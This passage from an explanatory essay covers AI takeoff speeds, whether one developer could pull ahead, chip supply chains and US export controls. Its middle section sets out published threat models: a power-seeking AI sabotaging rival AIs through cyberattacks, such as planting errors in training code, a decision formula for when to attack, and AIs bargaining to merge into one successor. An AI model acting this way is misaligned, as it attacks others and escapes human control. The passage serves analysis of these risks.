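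Kulveit and colleagues answer that companies influence the law too, as tobacco companies did for decades through lobbying and advertising. They also think that a vote would mean less if politicians relied on AI systems to write and interpret the laws. The political reply is strong as long as human officials carry out what voters decide, and weakens as governments replace those officials with AI. Still, *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) sets out how humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling every AI system. Similarly, bank customers today cannot inspect their bank's software but can sue if their savings disappear.

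Spending on people may also cost a firm less than the example implies. In the example, both firms earn 20% however large they become, but real firms run out of good investments and pay the surplus to their owners. An owner who gives away part of that surplus does not slow the firm's growth. An owner could also reinvest everything for 30 years, growing as fast as the ruthless firm, and then start spending on people. This would not help anyone in need during those 30 years, and it would work only if the owner, or the AI managing the fortune, still chose to help by then.

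Selection needs variation as well, and AI systems don't vary much, because a small number of developers supply their customers with identical copies of a few models. People also do most of the selecting at present. They made dogs friendly by keeping the friendly ones for thousands of years. Buyers could do the same with AI if they can tell a helpful system from one that only appears helpful. Hendrycks doubts that they can, because developers train systems on human approval, which rewards a convincing falsehood as readily as the truth.

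*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) notes that accounts of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted technological progress. A long plateau would give legislatures time to catch up. But slower progress would probably help less against gradual disempowerment than against a single system that tried to seize power, because there might be no moment of obvious danger at which everyone agreed to stop. Governments would have to act together against something profitable, possibly while wages were still rising.

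## Whether one developer could pull ahead of the rest

The arguments for and against having many rivals both depend on the rivals lasting. If one developer can get so far ahead that nobody catches up, today's competition only determines which developer ends up in charge.

### The argument from recursive self-improvement

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued since the 2000s that one developer is likely to pull ahead because of recursive self-improvement, in which an AI repeatedly redesigns itself to be more capable. People have never been able to do this because they cannot redesign their own brains. Yudkowsky thought a round of improvement might take anywhere from seconds to hours, since a processor performs billions of operations a second. He compared the process to a nuclear pile, where the reaction dies out if each splitting atom causes, on average, slightly less than one other to split,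 but grows until something stops it if the average is slightly more than one. A small gain in ability might therefore make ordinary progress accelerate so sharply that a rival only a few weeks behind would be too late to catch up.

Bostrom gave a more general version in *Superintelligence* (2014). The rate at which a system's intelligence I improves equals the effort O that goes into improving it, divided by the difficulty R of improving it further:

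dI/dt = O/R

While people do the research, the effort going into improving an AI system (O) depends on how many researchers its developer can hire. Once the system does most of the research, O rises in proportion to the system's intelligence (I), and if the difficulty of improving it (R) stays constant, intelligence grows exponentially. Bostrom compared the length of the takeoff, the rise from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, with the gap between the leading projects. If the takeoff lasts days, the leader will probably finish before the second project starts and gain a decisive strategic advantage. If it lasts decades, several projects will go through it at the same time.

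Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky at length in 2008, replied that a capable mind consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which different teams improve at different times, so no single insight could unlock intelligence. A team that improves one part, he argued, still needs other teams' improvements to the rest, and its own discovery soon leaks out. Farming and industry each made the world economy grow much faster, but neither let one small group outgrow everyone else combined. Hanson therefore expected AI developers to speed up together.

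Hanson and Yudkowsky each got something right about the AI that followed. Language models needed an enormous stock of human writing and very expensive hardware, which fits Hanson's picture better. But one general training method gave them skills in law, medicine and programming at once, which is closer to Yudkowsky's.

### Lead time and doubling time

A developer pulls far ahead only if its capability doubles in much less time than its lead over its nearest rival. If two developers follow the same path, with capability doubling every d months and the leader L months ahead, the leader is 2^(L/d) times as capable as the follower. With a two-month lead and a doubling every four months, the leader is 2^0.5, or about 1.4, times as capable. If capability doubled every week, two months would contain almost nine doublings, and the leader would be about 400 times as capable.

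Capability has no natural unit, so the factor has to refer to something measurable. One candidate is effective compute, which counts an improvement in software as if it were extra hardware. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a study for the American research organisation RAND, draws on estimates that software progress now doubles effective compute about every six months, and that automating AI research might cut this to one or two months. A two-month lead would mean 1.26 times as much effective compute at the current rate, and two to four times as much at the faster rate. Two to four times as much would be a large commercial advantage, but it is far below a factor of 400.

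If the time it takes to double capability stays constant, so does the leader's advantage. If two developers double every four months and one is two months ahead, the leader will always be ahead by a factor of 1.4. For that factor to grow, each doubling has to take less time than the one before. Suppose the first takes four months and each later one takes half as long as the last. The series 4 + 2 + 1 + … adds up to eight months, so in theory the leader reaches unlimited capability in month eight and the follower in month ten. Real systems would hit physical limits long before that, but for part of those two months no rival would have a system comparable to the leader's. If each doubling instead took 50% longer than the last, the fourth would take 13.5 months, and a two-month lead would by then put the leader ahead by a factor of only 1.1.

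There are practical reasons to doubt very short doubling times. Training a new model commonly takes three to six months, so a developer with a two-month lead might not complete one generation before its rival reached the same point. Current models also produce at most a few thousand tokens a second, far fewer than the billions of steps that Yudkowsky's estimate relied on, and people still have to install the chips and the power supply. But some improvements are quicker. A developer can change the tools and instructions around a model in an afternoon, and future systems might learn as they work, without a new training run.

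### Seven weeks at the top

So far, leading models have not stayed ahead for long. Epoch AI, an AI research group, combines many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the lead changed hands 17 times between then and June 2026, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*, which cites Epoch AI researcher Jaeho Lee. The median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. A company can stay ahead longer than any one of its models if it keeps releasing better ones.

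In mid-2026 the two best scores in Epoch AI's table were 161.3 for GPT-5.5 Pro and 161.0 for Claude Fable 5. The margin of error on each was more than ten points wide, so the difference was too small to show which model was better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 155.1 and Meta's Muse Spark 154.6. By late November Claude Fable 5.2 led Artificial Analysis's index, 18 points ahead of the best Chinese model.

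The followers are further behind the leaders than the leaders are from one another, and that gap has not shrunk lately. In a separate comparison, Epoch AI found that every model to lead the index since 2023 came from the United States, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. Edwards and Emberson (2026) found in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* that open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026, slightly more than the three months in a similar comparison from October 2025.

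Followers keep up partly because imitation is cheap. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, reject the idea that one company will end up with the whole market. In a natural monopoly, one firm can supply all customers at a lower cost than two firms could. AI shares some features of such a market, since training a model is very expensive and answering a question with it is cheap. But only the best model in the world is that expensive to train. Each further gain in capability takes a multiple of the compute that the last one took, while better algorithms keep lowering the price of any level already reached. A company willing to wait six months can therefore match today's best model for a fraction of what it cost.

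Customer data also gives the leader less of an advantage than it used to. Until late 2024, developers improved their models mostly by training them on more human writing, so a company with more users could hope to collect more training material. Now much of the improvement comes from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems in virtual environments and learns from its successes. This progress depends on how many good environments a company's engineers can build.

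Goldstein and Salib consider only the market for models, not chips or cloud computing. Also, a lag that hardly matters in selling software could matter a great deal during a takeoff, because at one doubling a month, a developer six months behind would trail by a factor of 64.

### Unreleased models

Public scores also cover only the models that developers have chosen to release. Epoch AI's table includes one unreleased system, Google DeepMind's AI Co-Mathematician, but gives it no score. A developer whose newest model is very good at AI research has a reason to keep it in-house and sell a weaker one, because rivals could use the stronger model for their own research or train on its outputs if it were released. If OpenAI builds a model that designs a better successor, and then sells access to the successor, a competitor can start from there without repeating the earlier steps. Recursive self-improvement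 therefore helps the leader most if the leader keeps its best models secret.

If all developers held their models back equally long, the public ranking would be correct but out of date. The danger is that one developer holds its models back longer than the rest. It might even fall to third place in the public ranking while its unreleased models pull ahead.

A developer that keeps its best product secret loses income it needs to pay for the next training run. Secrets also leak when staff change employers, and a spy who steals the weights closes the gap in a day. But a company with patient investors or government backing could go without the income for some months, which could be long enough to pull ahead if doubling times are short.

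### How strong the feedback is

AI systems clearly contribute to AI research already. Anthropic and OpenAI have published data on how AI affects their research, for example in the documents accompanying Claude Mythos and GPT-5.6. METR (2026), an organisation that assesses the risks of frontier AI, called these data useful but said developers could release much more. Two people who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* wrote METR's note.

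According to the note, people who disagree about recursive self-improvement often mean different things by the term. Some apply it to any help AI gives with AI research, and by that standard recursive self-improvement has begun. Others reserve it for feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or for research that needs no people at all. The two economists avoid the term and instead examine whether the feedback is strong enough for what they call "self-sustaining acceleration".

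The share of research that AI performs is a poor measure of whether one developer could pull ahead. Suppose AI takes over 80% of the work at a developer and does it instantly, while the other 20%, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. Research then goes five times as fast, because a fifth of the original time remains. This speedup happens only once. Progress keeps accelerating only if better models keep shortening the remaining fifth, or keep finding better ideas per experiment, faster than new ideas become harder to find.

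METR is least certain about the strength of the link between more capable models and faster progress in algorithms. An acceleration could die out for lack of data, experiments or compute. Models could also get much better at writing algorithms but little better at anything else. The two economists do not find the evidence for any of these limits overwhelming, and cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. They call their own numerical estimates very loose.

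Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* is more sceptical. It argues that although models will become central to AI development, friction will waste a growing share of the effort. For example, ten thousand agents working on one problem will repeat much of one another's work. Progress would then be closer to linear than explosive. If so, a follower would have time to catch up, but nobody has yet measured the friction well enough to know.

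### When a leader can shut out the others

A developer might need only a modest lead if it used that lead to sabotage its rivals. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein study this in their work on the polarity problem. In their simplest model, the first power-seeking AI to become capable of it attacks the second, and the second tries to build a defence in time. The attack succeeds, and leaves one system in control, if

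attack time < lag time + defence time

where lag time is how much later the second system begins its takeoff. The length of the takeoff does not appear, although it was central for Bostrom. It cancels out because the model assumes that both systems take equally long over it, so a slow takeoff delays the attack and the defence by the same amount.

In one of their examples, the average lag is 60 days, an attack takes about six days and a defence takes about three, and the first system almost certainly wins. With a lag of 15 days, an attack of 30 and a defence of three, its chance of winning falls to about 0.3%. (They give no unit for these times, but days fit their discussion.) A close race therefore doesn't protect against a quick attack. A developer that loses the top position after seven weeks was at most seven weeks ahead of the model that overtook it, but a five-week attack would still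 be over before the rival could respond.

The most likely weapon is a cyberattack. The leading system could delete a rival's models, or plant small errors in the training code so that the rival's next model performs poorly for no apparent reason. Attackers have the advantage when both sides have put little effort into computer security. If the attacker and the defender each find one flaw in a large program, they have probably found different ones, so the attacker can get in through the flaw the defender missed. With enough effort, a defender can find nearly every flaw and keep the attacker out. Developers can shorten the time they will need to defend themselves by repairing their systems before an AI capable of such attacks exists. Scarce chips could also help by making attacks slower to prepare.

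In a more realistic version, the leading AI chooses whether to attack. If p is its estimate of the chance of success, it attacks when

p × V + (1 − p) × F > N

where V is the value to it of victory, F of failure and N of leaving its rivals alone. Suppose V is 100 and N is 60. If a failed attack costs little, so that F is 50, the AI attacks whenever p is above 20%. If failure is ruinous and F is 0, p has to be above 60%. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein therefore recommend making failure costly, for instance through trade that an attacker would lose.

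Additional rivals make victory harder, since the attacker has to defeat all of them. If it has a 90% chance against each of four rivals, and these chances are independent, it has a 66% chance of defeating all four. That figure is too low if the rivals share software with the same flaws, and too high if the attacker has to divide its effort between them. An AI that is unsure whether it is first has more reason to defend itself than to attack, because a hidden leader might strike while it was fighting the others. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein also concede that adding developers might not make people safer overall, because a larger group would find it harder to agree never to build power-seeking systems.

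The model assumes that a finished defence works forever, that there is only one round, and that the weaker systems cannot act together. A leader with 40% of all power could defeat four rivals with 15% each if it met them one at a time, but not if they combined. These simplifications probably make a single winner look more likely than it is. However, the attacker in the model is an AI acting for itself, and a company or government could direct its AI to sabotage competitors long before any AI sought power of its own.

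### An economic lead that compounds

One side could also win slowly, by earning more than its rival and investing the difference. Sytsma calls the result a decisive economic advantage, a self-reinforcing lead that grows until the follower can no longer restore the balance. His model tracks the gaps between a leading economy and a follower in AI quality, how widely they use AI, and hardware.

Three loops can widen these gaps. In an intelligence explosion, better AI speeds up AI research. In what Sytsma calls the development flywheel, wide use of AI produces experience that improves it, which leads to wider use. In the third loop, income from AI pays for data centres, which allow more use, learning and income. A hardware shortage can slow the leader but still help it overall if the follower can't afford to build as much.

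Imitation works against all of this. When hardware is plentiful, the flywheel beats imitation if

βρ > λₓλ_z

Here β is how strongly wider use improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology increases use. The two λs are the rates at which the gaps in technology and in use would change without these effects, and both are negative if the follower tends to catch up. In one of Sytsma's illustrations, β and ρ are 0.9 and both λs are −0.2. The lead grows because βρ is 0.81 and the product of the λs is only 0.04. In another, β is 0.05, ρ is 0.1 and both λs are −0.25. The follower catches up because βρ is 0.005, which is less than the λs' product of 0.0625. Nobody has measured β or ρ for advanced AI, so Sytsma let each take any value from 0 to 1. If Goldstein and Salib are right that data from users now matters little, β is probably at the low end of that range.

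Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations with randomly chosen values. In 39% to 62% of them, depending on the length of the head start and how quickly investment responds, the leader earned more than 100 times as much as the follower within 20 years. In 20% to 24%, the follower would eventually catch up. In the rest, the gap grew slowly, and the leader was on average only 30% richer after 20 years. The hundredfold gap took a median of about 10 years to develop with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one, according to Sytsma's newsletter summary, also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*.

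These shares are not probabilities, because they depend mainly on how often the runs assume an intelligence explosion, which Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed about. Sytsma drew λₓ evenly from the range −0.3 to 0.5, and any value above zero means that a technological lead reinforces itself. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs therefore assumed an intelligence explosion, and 1,942 of those (about 78%) reached the hundredfold gap. Of the roughly 1,500 others, only 82 (about 5%) reached it, 80 of them through the hardware loop.

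The upper limit of 0.5 is largely a guess. To reach it, Sytsma assumed that automation makes software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of a country's AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the extra speed after others imitate it. The leader would keep less if rivals copied quickly and more if it kept its work secret. Even at the limit, the explosion would be slow by Yudkowsky's standards. A twofold technological lead would become fourfold after 1.4 years and sixteenfold after 2.8, if nothing else affected it.

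Sytsma also used the model to estimate how long a follower could wait before acting. In this test, the follower waited until the leader was five times richer, then tried hard to hold back the leader's research and hardware. Without an intelligence explosion, this prevented the hundredfold gap in 93% of cases. With one, it prevented the gap in only 12%, although acting earlier helped.

Sytsma assumed that AI can replace human workers completely and stays under control, and he left out alliances and third countries. The model measures income rather than power, and a country 100 times poorer than its rival might still have nuclear weapons. The winning economy could also contain many competing AI developers, so a decisive economic advantage for the United States would not by itself make OpenAI or Anthropic a singleton.

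### Mergers, governments and bargains

A leader with enough money could also eliminate its rivals by buying them, hiring away their researchers or outbidding them for data centres. This would probably take too long to decide a race between competitors only months apart, and competition authorities can block mergers. But if training costs keep rising and investors lose patience, companies may run out of money at about the same time and sell to whoever is left. Goldstein and Salib's cheap followers would survive this longer than companies that try to stay at the frontier.

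A government could nationalise its country's developers or force them into one project, as in the proposals for a single Western project that Forethought examined. If China did the same, only two projects might be left, and one takeoff, successful act of sabotage or successful preventive attack would be enough to produce a singleton.

The AI systems might also make a deal, since fighting is wasteful and two powerful systems would both gain by dividing in advance what they would otherwise fight over. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein doubt that they could. Following the political scientist James Fearon, they argue that rational opponents fight anyway because each side gains by lying about its strength and neither can trust the other to keep its word. A weaker AI that gave up some of its compute in exchange for peace would then be easier to attack.

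AI systems may have ways around this that governments lack. Two of them could let each other inspect their code, or jointly build a successor that pursues both sets of goals, weighted by how strong each side was at the time. If both then handed control to the successor, neither would have to trust the other. The successor would be a singleton by Bostrom's definition, even though it came about by agreement rather than conquest. Whether people benefited would depend on whether either system had bargained on their behalf.

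## The competition for chips

How fast an AI developer can grow depends partly on hardware. Better software gets more out of each chip, but a developer still needs chips to run experiments and serve customers. Since late 2024, at least one part of the AI chip supply chain has nearly always fallen short of demand, so AI companies compete not only for users but also for the output of a few factories, most of them in Taiwan and South Korea.

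### From design to data centre

Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon design most of the AI chips in use outside China, but none of them manufactures its own. They send their designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. The foundry for the most advanced chips is almost always TSMC in Taiwan. TSMC prints circuits onto silicon discs with lithography machines, which project a pattern using light. Finer circuits need shorter wavelengths of light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which has the shortest wavelength in commercial use.

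Export controls keep EUV machines out of China. The country's leading foundry, SMIC, can print small circuits with older machines by exposing the same layer several times, but this is slower and costs more. According to Epoch AI, SMIC's best process in mass production fits 113 million transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing, into a square millimetre. That is about half the density of the TSMC process used for Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

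A less mature process also leaves more defects, and a larger piece of silicon is more likely to contain one. If defects fall at random, the share of pieces without any is e^(−D·A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the area. If D were 0.2, then 26% of pieces measuring 6.65 square centimetres would be free of defects, compared with 45% of pieces measuring 4 square centimetres. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used two pieces of the larger size. The company switched to the smaller size for its 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, probably for this reason.

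The printed silicon does the arithmetic, but it sits idle unless data reaches it quickly. The data comes from high-bandwidth memory, which is made of stacked memory chips. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. In a last step called advanced packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and the memory side by side on a thin layer of silicon that connects them with thousands of short wires. One of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two large pieces of processor silicon and eight stacks of memory.

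Data-centre operators then have to find buildings, cooling and electricity. By January 2026 the world's AI chips needed more than 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City uses, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026).

### The memory shortage

The scarcest component of AI chips has changed over time. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four big American chip designers. In late 2024 and early 2025, packaging limited chip production, and the four designers used nearly all of TSMC's packaging capacity. TSMC then expanded that capacity, and memory became the main constraint. By the second half of 2025, the four were using almost all of the world's supply of high-bandwidth memory.

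Memory is still the most likely limit on output in late 2026. All three manufacturers had effectively sold out by May, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. Newer chips worsen the shortage because each one needs more memory. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, twice as much as the earlier H200. The four designers spent $52 billion on components in 2025, up from $22 billion the year before, and memory accounted for about two thirds of the increase.

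Processors have been easier to get than high-bandwidth memory. AI chips took only about 11% of the world's most advanced processor wafers in 2024 and 2025, and smartphones and computers took much of the rest. An AI chip designer that needed more wafers could outbid a phone company, but it had almost no buyers outside AI to outbid for high-bandwidth memory. Processors may become the next shortage, because Nvidia is moving to a newer TSMC process with its Rubin chips, and AI will take a larger share of that process's capacity.

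### Getting chips when they are sold out

Some large customers have reportedly offered to finance new production lines for SK Hynix, including the EUV machines. Others promise to buy for years ahead, which gives suppliers the confidence to build more capacity. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) puts the year's data centre spending at about $670 billion for the biggest American technology companies, or 2% of US output, and almost $1 trillion worldwide.

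A company can also design its own chips. Google has done this the longest, and its partner Broadcom shipped about 800,000 of Google's TPU processors in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Together they had the computing power of two million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia processor that analysts use as a common unit. This was twice as much computing power as in the previous quarter. Amazon also produces its own chips in large numbers, while Microsoft and Meta make far fewer. Companies that design their own chips avoid paying Nvidia's profit margin, but Google still depends on TSMC and the three memory companies.

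Developers without their own data centres rent computing power. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, and get most of it from Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. Google therefore supplies Anthropic with computing power while competing with it for customers. Elon Musk's SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, also competes with Anthropic. It built Colossus 1 in Tennessee, for a time the largest AI data centre in the world, and Epoch AI now lists Anthropic as the user. SpaceX also rents capacity to Google.

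Suppliers invest in their customers too. Microsoft owns a large stake in OpenAI, and both Amazon and Google have put billions of dollars into Anthropic. In November 2025 Microsoft and Nvidia announced that they would invest up to $15 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic agreed to buy $30 billion of computing power from Microsoft. Such deals give a young company access to hardware it could not otherwise afford. They also give the supplier a financial stake in a company when it may have to choose between that company's orders and a rival's.

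### Who has the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives estimates of how much computing power five leading developers were using at the end of 2025, in H100 equivalents:

| Developer | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
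| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The intervals for the first two overlap so much that either could have been ahead. Together the five used about 6.1 million H100 equivalents, less than 40% of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were running worldwide. Much of the rest served cloud customers or the other products of companies like Google and Meta.

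Ownership of AI computing power is more concentrated than its use. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter of the world's total.

About 72% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips that China makes itself, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Individual sites differ even more. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia cost about $6.4 billion and has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2, the largest data centre in the world, which implies that Colossus 2 has the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

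These national figures leave out chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, estimated that such rentals could provide a quarter of China's AI computing power by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. If 10% of the world's AI computing power is in China and Chinese companies rent a quarter of what they use from abroad, they use about 13% of the world's total.

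### Rivals with the same suppliers

People can choose a chatbot from half a dozen companies, but nearly all of those companies depend on TSMC to make their chips and on the same three memory makers. Most also buy from Nvidia, directly or through a cloud company.

Dependence on the same suppliers weakens some of the benefits of having many rivals. A fire or an earthquake at TSMC, or a war over Taiwan, would slow all the American developers at once. China might suffer more than the United States. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as the American economy to shocks in semiconductor supply, partly because Chinese factories put so many chips into other products. A security flaw in Nvidia's software could also affect developers who share nothing else.

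Relying on a competitor's data centres is a different problem. If Google or SpaceX decided that Anthropic had become too dangerous a rival, it could decline to renew a contract, and Anthropic could not quickly replace that much capacity while other developers were also short of it. So far suppliers have had good reasons to keep several customers. Epoch AI notes that four or five companies account for about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and a seller in that position would be much worse off if one of them absorbed the others. But a developer that rents out data centres might give up that income if it were close to a decisive advantage.

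### American controls before November 2026

The American government has used these bottlenecks against China since October 2022, when it restricted sales of advanced AI chips and of the machines that make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which writes the rules, said it aimed to limit China's access to chips critical for military advantage.

The agency kept adding rules to close gaps in the earlier ones. The first version restricted chips based partly on how fast they exchanged data with other chips, so Nvidia sold China versions with slower connections. In October 2023 the agency replaced this test with one based on computing power per unit of area, as Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains, and extended the licence requirement to some 40 other countries through which chips might pass. In December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory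 to the controls. Chinese buyers stocked up while they could, and Samsung alone shipped them an estimated seven million stacks that month, worth about $1.4 billion.

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have rationed chips across most of the world. It would have let close allies buy chips freely and barred sales to China. Every country in between, from Switzerland to Saudi Arabia, could have imported chips with the computing power of about 50,000 H100s over three years, according to Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025), or up to twice that if it adopted American controls. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

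In late 2025 the United States loosened its ban on chip sales to China by approving sales of Nvidia's H200, a chip one generation behind the best. The Institute for Progress estimated that the new rule could let in up to a million chips, with about four times the computing power of all the chips China could make in a year. Sellers had to certify that the exports would not make American customers wait longer. But Beijing reportedly urged some companies to hold off and buy Chinese chips instead, according to eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US*.

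### The rule on renting abroad

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not buy a Blackwell chip could usually rent one in Malaysia, because American law controlled where chips went but barely restricted who used them. In January 2025, ChinaTalk's podcast *EMERGENCY EDITION* described ByteDance, which owns TikTok, as a top customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's 16 November rule closes most of this route. Anyone who supplies advanced chips to a data centre, in any country, now needs a licence if they know the centre will give a Chinese company access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", the American measure of computing power. This equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), or about 330 of Nvidia's newer chips, according to VOA's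 *US moves to restrict China's remote access to advanced SI chips*. OpenAI used more than 2,000 times this amount of computing power at the end of 2025.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the limit applies to the combined capacity of linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting one job between two buildings. The limit also covers access through intermediaries, and companies from other restricted countries such as Russia and Iran. A data centre needs permission to take on a large Chinese customer even after its chips have arrived. Data centres that already had such customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence. Suppliers have to check who a data centre's customers are and who owns those customers. Systems that recommend products or videos are exempt if the operator files for the exemption.

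The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the recipient is headquartered in the United States and its supplier reports monthly. Chip factories must apply stricter screening to the companies whose designs they make. The AI Diffusion Rule has been formally rescinded.

A company could still rent 700 H100s from each of twenty unconnected operators without any operator passing the limit. Together, the chips could answer many customers' questions, but they would be far less useful for training a large model, because training requires chips to exchange data constantly and linking the sites would bring them under the rule.

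It is unclear whether the government enforces the rule consistently. Tang (2026) reported in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* that the rule came days after Jensen Huang resigned as head of Nvidia, following scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed. American authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. According to Global News' *Trump administration moves to block Chinese remote access to U.S. AI tech*, the Treasury Secretary had accused the Commerce Department of acting late against Megaspeed, and President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have held back to avoid a quarrel with Beijing.

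### What the controls have achieved

The controls have held back China's chip industry. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s. Nvidia will make about 5.9 million faster chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei's chips will therefore provide less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* also arrived at 4%, even though it assumed that Huawei would make two million chips.

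Memory is Huawei's main difficulty. About 510,000 of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory that the company stockpiled or smuggled in. China's own high-bandwidth memory is enough for only about 240,000. The other 750,000 use a slower type, which is adequate for processing a user's question but poor for generating the answer. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then has only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. The memory rule of December 2024 may prove to be the most effective of the export controls, despite Samsung's rush of deliveries.

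The ban on importing finished chips has worked less well. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100 equivalents into China by the end of 2025. Its middle estimate is 660,000, which would be about a third of China's AI computing power. One sign of the smuggling is that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China.

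It is harder to say how much the controls have slowed Chinese models. These have trailed American ones by an average of seven months, which is surprisingly little for a country with a seventh of the hardware. One explanation is that following takes fewer resources than leading, as Goldstein and Salib argue, so a developer in second place needs far fewer chips. Another is that chips got through despite the controls. Both are probably true, and past data can't separate their effects because nobody has ever fully cut Chinese developers off from foreign chips. The new rule will be a better test. If Chinese models fall well behind during 2027, that will suggest access to foreign chips mattered a great deal, though the simultaneous American crackdown on distillation will complicate the comparison.

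Chinese developers say the chip shortage hurts them. eWeek quoted one who said that meeting daily demand took up most of their computing power and left little for next-generation research. According to a leaked, unconfirmed transcript examined in Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, DeepSeek's founder said that Huawei had allotted his company about 16,000 processors, which he thought were equivalent to about 4,000 of Nvidia's. With that much computing power, a company can make an excellent model by copying and refining known methods, but it can't run many large experiments that might fail.

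### The argument over the American lead

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) makes the fullest case for tightening the controls. It argues that AI could let a dictatorship do without human enforcers, and that whichever country leads will set the rules for everyone. China already has the talent, energy and data, and lacks only chips. Anthropic thinks the United States could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months by 2028 if it stops smuggling, foreign rentals and distillation. More chips also allow more experiments, which produce better algorithms, so the lead would tend to grow.

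Anthropic argues that a long American lead would also improve safety. If Chinese models are close behind, American developers will feel pressure to skip tests before a release, and governments will hesitate to regulate. A long lead would give them time to test and regulate. Anthropic also expects China to negotiate more seriously about safety if it is far behind.

Critics dispute several of these steps. Huang has long argued that the United States benefits if Nvidia sells more chips in China. A common version is that Chinese developers who depend on Nvidia have less reason to help Huawei improve. Anthropic replies that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before the controls began. Beijing has also reportedly discouraged Chinese companies from buying the H200, even though its sale is permitted. This supports Anthropic's reply because it suggests that Beijing wants independence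 with or without the controls.

Kyle Chan, in written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, questioned whether the United States and China are in the same race. Chinese policymakers, he wrote, care more about efficient models, wide adoption and AI in the physical world than about reaching AGI first. The shortage of chips is one reason for these priorities. If he is right, US export controls may give the United States a lead in a contest that matters less to Beijing than Washington thinks, while pushing Chinese developers to get more out of fewer chips. Anthropic partly agrees, warning that China could gain the advantage with slightly weaker models if it put them to use faster.

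The safety argument is also incomplete, because a lead over China would not by itself slow the race between American companies, which overtake one another every few weeks. The government would have to use the extra time to impose rules on them. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the policy, since it competes with cheap Chinese models and with Chinese buyers for scarce hardware.

If the policy succeeds, it could help produce a singleton. At the current pace, with software progress doubling effective compute every six months, a lead of 12 to 24 months means having four to 16 times as much. If automated research cut the doubling time to two months, the same lead would mean having 64 to about 4,000 times as much. That could well give one country, or one company in it, a decisive strategic advantage. Anthropic wants democracies to have a lead of 12 to 24 months and treats it as a deterrent.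 If Forethought's worries about concentrated power are right, the first question is who inside the democracy controls the systems.

### How scarcity changes the risk

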